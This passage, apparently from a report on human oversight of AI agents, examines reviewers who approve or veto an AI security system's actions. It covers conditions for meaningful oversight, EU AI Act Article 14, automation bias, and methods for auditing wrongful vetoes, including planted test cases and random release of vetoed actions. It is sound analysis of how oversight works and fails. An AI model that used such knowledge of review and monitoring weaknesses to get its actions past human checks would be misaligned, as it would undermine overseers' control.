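Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what each option would do. Sterz and colleagues don't require complete knowledge, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The hurried engineer's review is worth $25,000 per case, so three minutes can be enough to make a useful decision even if the engineer can't be confident in it.

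Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available options and carry it out. Haste alone doesn't remove it, since Sterz and colleagues count even a reflexive press of a stop button as a real decision. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can a job too dull for anyone to concentrate on.

A person with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. An engineer who vetoes the cut-off only to avoid blame doesn't meet this condition. Conflicting duties can also undermine fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. An engineer whose bonus depends on keeping payments running has a similar conflict.

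On this account, an engineer who had no way to learn where the intruder was isn't morally responsible for missing it, but whoever set the three-minute limit may be. Sterz and colleagues say that several people can share responsibility, and warn against treating their account as a legal definition.

The four conditions concern what reviewers are able and willing to do, so meeting them doesn't guarantee a sensible approval threshold. An engineer with a working button, the right logs, a clear head and good intentions could still refuse every action worth less than $200,000.

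### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties, but only for high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems used in sensitive areas, such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and safety components of regulated products. A system that defends an ordinary company's network may well fall outside both groups.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision as of July 2026, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. A stop button suits a machine that is harmless when stopped, but it is less useful when an intruder is already in the network, because stopping the AI system leaves the company with a default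 that may be worse than the system's action.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This is the "both must approve" rule from the earlier comparison of approval layers. It reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful vetoes.

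None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use by those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterward. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

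### How providers and deployers share the duties

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

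In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this division doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and the time for each decision. In the running example, the AI system's provider can't do much about the three-minute limit or the queue of other requests.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't meet its duty just by telling the engineer that people tend to trust machines too much, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. They also argue that deployers plausibly have a duty to address automation bias as far as they control its causes. These are interpretations of a law that no court has yet applied.

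Enforcing either duty would be difficult. One bad approval can't prove automation bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Rerunning a company's decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records, including when overseers made each decision. Two hundred approvals at two-second intervals, for example, would suggest automation bias.

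Giving a reviewer formal authority may also fail to satisfy data protection law, which separately restricts fully automated decisions about people. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a lender's final decision rested decisively on an automated score, even if a person could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still make automated decisions in this sense.

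### Whether the law covers wrongful vetoes

Article 14 names automation bias but not algorithm aversion or any other bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate mistakes that leave people in charge. An overseer who wrongly rejects a recommendation still makes the decision, whereas one who wrongly follows it in effect lets the machine decide.

They also see a perverse incentive. A provider worried about its legal duty could design its system to present its outputs as uncertain, so that overseers reject more of them. Rejecting good outputs would harm the deployer and anyone who lost a benefit or a correct diagnosis as a result.

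The Act partly addresses such refusals. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a wrongful veto can increase those risks, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning of a bleed in the brain. Understanding a system's limits and interpreting its output correctly should also help an overseer avoid both kinds of error. But Article 14 isn't meant to prevent a veto that costs a company $500,000 and harms nobody's health, safety or rights, so a company that wants to find such vetoes has to look for them itself.

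### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, as the European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) explains. The company puts the engineer in this position if it sets a three-minute limit, supplies a misleading screen and then blames whoever pressed "approve". Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it.

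The TechDispatch compares this to air crashes that investigators attributed to "pilot error", a label that can hide poor training, confusing displays and pressure from the airline. It recommends asking why the procedures made the mistake likely. This is fairer to the engineer and gives the company a better chance of preventing the next mistake.

Visible blame for approvals also changes what reviewers decide. Suppose blame for a harmful cut-off feels like an extra $200,000 loss to the hurried engineer. The engineer will then approve only when the revised estimate is above about $86,000, and the review's value falls from $25,000 per case to about $16,000. If the blame feels like an extra $375,000 loss, the threshold rises to about $143,000 and the review is worth nothing.

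Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after overriding a system may let a bad output through when they can't think of a good justification for the override. They also expect accountability to make people more attentive, so removing it would be a poor solution. A company can keep people attentive without favouring either decision by requiring the same short record for approvals and vetoes.

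Some people want more personal responsibility for decisions. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, an opinion article, describes a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible for a lending model's mistakes. It argues that companies spend money on trained overseers when they face legal liability, but write a policy document when they risk only their reputation. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements to support it. A manager who was liable only for approvals would also have a reason to reject good loans.

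### The outcome that nobody sees

The company can see what happens after the engineer approves a cut-off, but after a veto the servers stay connected and nobody sees what disconnecting them would have done. Even if the intruder then steals the card data, the company doesn't learn whether the cut-off would have prevented the theft, because it might have come too late.

Engineers see the harm from their wrongful approvals but rarely the gains lost through their wrongful vetoes, so experience alone may teach them to refuse more. A company that judged the AI system only by its approved actions would also be misled. The cut-offs that the careful engineer approves gain $322,000 on average, more than three times the $100,000 average for all the proposals.

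Medicine can sometimes avoid the problem because doctors can find out what was wrong with a patient whatever the reviewer decided. The World Economic Forum article describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases. Where they disagreed with the tool, they were right nearly nine times in ten. Later evidence could settle who was right by showing whether the patient had a blood clot. The result covers only the disagreements, so it doesn't show how often radiologists accepted the tool's mistakes. When a reviewer vetoes a cut-off, there is no comparable fact for a later test to reveal.

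### Four ways to check a veto

Seeded test cases are invented or old proposals with known answers that the company mixes in with the real ones. The TechDispatch recommends simulated anomalies to keep operators alert, and these can also test how well operators decide. To measure wrongful vetoes, the company has to plant good high-variance actions as well as bad ones. In the study of 1,053 Claude Code testers, the only planted case was an obviously dangerous command.

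Planted cases can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If 1% of real proposals are bad and the company replaces one proposal in 20 with a planted bad one, engineers see bad proposals about six times as often as before and may become stricter. They may also recognise the tests. The company should tell engineers that tests occur, make sure that approving a planted proposal has no effect, and suspend tests during a real break-in, when they would take time from real decisions.

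Simulation means replaying the situation in a model of the network with the vetoed action carried out. The company can rerun the same case under many assumptions without harming anyone, although it still has to protect any customer data it uses. Simulation works best for effects that stay inside a computer. A copy of the network can show whether the cut-off would have blocked a known route to the servers, but the company has to guess how many customers would have left and what the intruder would have tried next. If the AI system helped to build the simulator, the simulator may contain the same mistake that the veto was meant to catch.

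In an independent second review, another engineer judges the same evidence without seeing the first decision or its result. The TechDispatch describes a sequential version, in which the second person checks the first one's decision, and a parallel version, in which neither knows what the other decided. The parallel version is better for an audit because the first answer can't influence the second. Giving the second engineer three minutes can reveal inconsistent thresholds, while allowing an hour can reveal mistakes caused by haste. But agreement doesn't prove that the veto was right, since both engineers may fear the same kind of loss or read the same misleading screen. If the second engineer finds a serious mistake while someone can still correct it, the company can't ethically keep quiet to protect its audit.

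Random release is the only one of the four that produces real outcomes for vetoed actions. The company carries out a small random share of them, for example one in ten, and counts each result ten times. Because the selection is random, the results fairly represent all eligible vetoes.

The ethical limits are much tighter here because the company deliberately does something that a responsible person judged harmful. It should release only reversible actions with small possible losses, such as buying a little extra server capacity, and never ones that threaten anyone's safety, rights or data. The results therefore can't show whether vetoes of payment cut-offs are right. Random release also weakens the veto. If one veto in ten has no effect, reviewers lack causal power in those cases, and for a high-risk system the practice would be hard to reconcile with the override power in Article 14. At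 a minimum, reviewers need to know which kinds of vetoed action the company might release and be able to make any veto final.

### Auditing 200 vetoes

Suppose a company recorded 200 vetoes last year. It picks 20 at random and simulates the blocked actions, and 14 go well in the simulation. The company would estimate that 70% of all the vetoes stopped an action that would have gone well. The 95% interval for this small sample runs from about 46% to 88%, or about 91 to 176 of the 200 vetoes. If the company simulated 80 vetoes and found the same share, the interval would narrow to about 59% to 80%. These intervals account for random sampling but not for errors in the simulator.

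The choice of which vetoes to examine has to be random. If managers pick the ones that people complained about, the share of missed opportunities will look too high. A company may examine risky cases more often, as the TechDispatch advises, but it then has to give each of those cases less weight when it estimates the overall share.

A veto isn't wrong just because the action would have had a good outcome, so a 70% share doesn't by itself mean the reviewer decided badly. The next table shows how the vetoed actions would have turned out if they had all been payment cut-offs like the one in the running example.

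| Engineer | Threshold | Vetoed cut-offs that would have helped | Average value of vetoed cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $0 | 27% | −$249,000 |
| Hurried | $0 | 42% | −$96,000 |
| Careful | $200,000 | 39% | −$122,000 |
| Hurried | $200,000 | 52% | $30,000 |
| Refuses everything | none | 58% | $100,000 |

More than a quarter of the careful engineer's vetoes in the first row stop a cut-off that would have helped. All of the engineer's vetoes were still right, because the evidence at the time pointed to a loss. The interval from 46% to 88% excludes the first three rows but includes the last two. The audit therefore suggests that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer is a hurried engineer with a strict threshold or someone who refuses everything. The AI system's proposals may also be better than the company assumed, in which case more of the vetoed ones would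 go well whoever reviewed them.

The company also has to weigh the outcomes, not just count them. If the 14 good actions would each have gained $100,000 and the six bad ones would each have lost $300,000, the 20 vetoes saved the company a net $400,000.

High variance makes averages hard to measure. If the simulated values have a standard deviation of $500,000, the 95% confidence interval for the average of 20 cases extends about $234,000 on either side. The company would have to simulate about 200 vetoes, which is all of them, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the vetoed actions were worth $100,000 on average.

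An overall average can also hide conservative errors. In the third row, the vetoed cut-offs would have lost $122,000 on average, so the vetoes were worthwhile as a group. But 36% of them stopped cut-offs that the engineer valued at between zero and $200,000, and these would have gained $100,000 on average. The company can use the engineer's recorded estimates to find these vetoes and apply the earlier test for a conservative error to them first.

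### Correcting the threshold

The simplest correction is to set the criteria before any proposal arrives. For example, the company could tell its engineers to approve a cut-off whenever the discounted gain is above $5,000 and nothing threatens ruin. An engineer who follows the rule can cite it if anyone later asks why the servers went offline. The TechDispatch recommends giving operators such criteria where no objectively right answer exists, and telling them which kind of error does more harm. A false alarm in fraud detection annoys a customer, for example, while a missed tumour in cancer screening can be fatal. A fixed rule can become outdated, though, and engineers need permission to depart from it when they know something it doesn't account for.

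The company also has to judge decisions by what the engineer knew at the time. An auditor who already knows about the lost sales will find it hard to believe that the cut-off looked sensible. The company can prevent this by saving the screen, the logs and the engineer's estimate at the moment of decision, and hiding the result until the auditor has given a verdict. The auditor should also get a mixture of good and bad results, because an auditor who reviews only disasters can guess the result before seeing it.

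Managers can review actions as a set, such as every approval and veto from the past quarter. This applies the earlier argument about pooling risks to how a company treats its staff. If ten approved cut-offs gained $1 million overall, managers can judge the two that failed as part of that result instead of as separate failures. The review should include the estimated gains missed because of vetoes, or managers will discuss only the losses from acting.

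A risk budget goes further by setting in advance how much a team may lose without having to defend individual decisions. Suppose a team approves ten independent cut-offs a quarter, each with the usual average gain of $100,000 and standard deviation of $500,000. The team has about a 5% chance of losing more than $1.6 million in total, so the company could set the budget there. Exceeding it would also be a warning that the cut-offs may be worse than assumed, because the chance of doing so rises to about 35% if they actually lose $100,000 on average.

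Budgets can also distort decisions. A team that has used most of its budget by the second month may refuse good actions in the third, while a team with plenty left may take bad ones. The company can reduce this distortion by measuring losses over a rolling period and by excluding from every budget any action that could ruin the company.

No published study seems to have measured how any of these four corrections affects people who review AI agents. The nearest evidence comes from Zara, where franchise managers followed price recommendations more often after a screen showed their results compared with the previous year's. Because the screen covered a whole set of prices, this finding gives some support for reviewing decisions together. But clothing managers face small, frequent risks, so the effect could be much weaker for an engineer who rarely sees a payment cut-off.

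A company should also check how good its AI system's proposals are before it persuades engineers to approve more of them, because their high threshold for approval may be protecting the company from bad ones. It can then plant good and bad cases to test whether the correction worked. If engineers approve more of both kinds but still tell them apart equally well, their threshold has fallen. If they approve many more bad actions and hardly any more good ones, they have probably stopped reading carefully.
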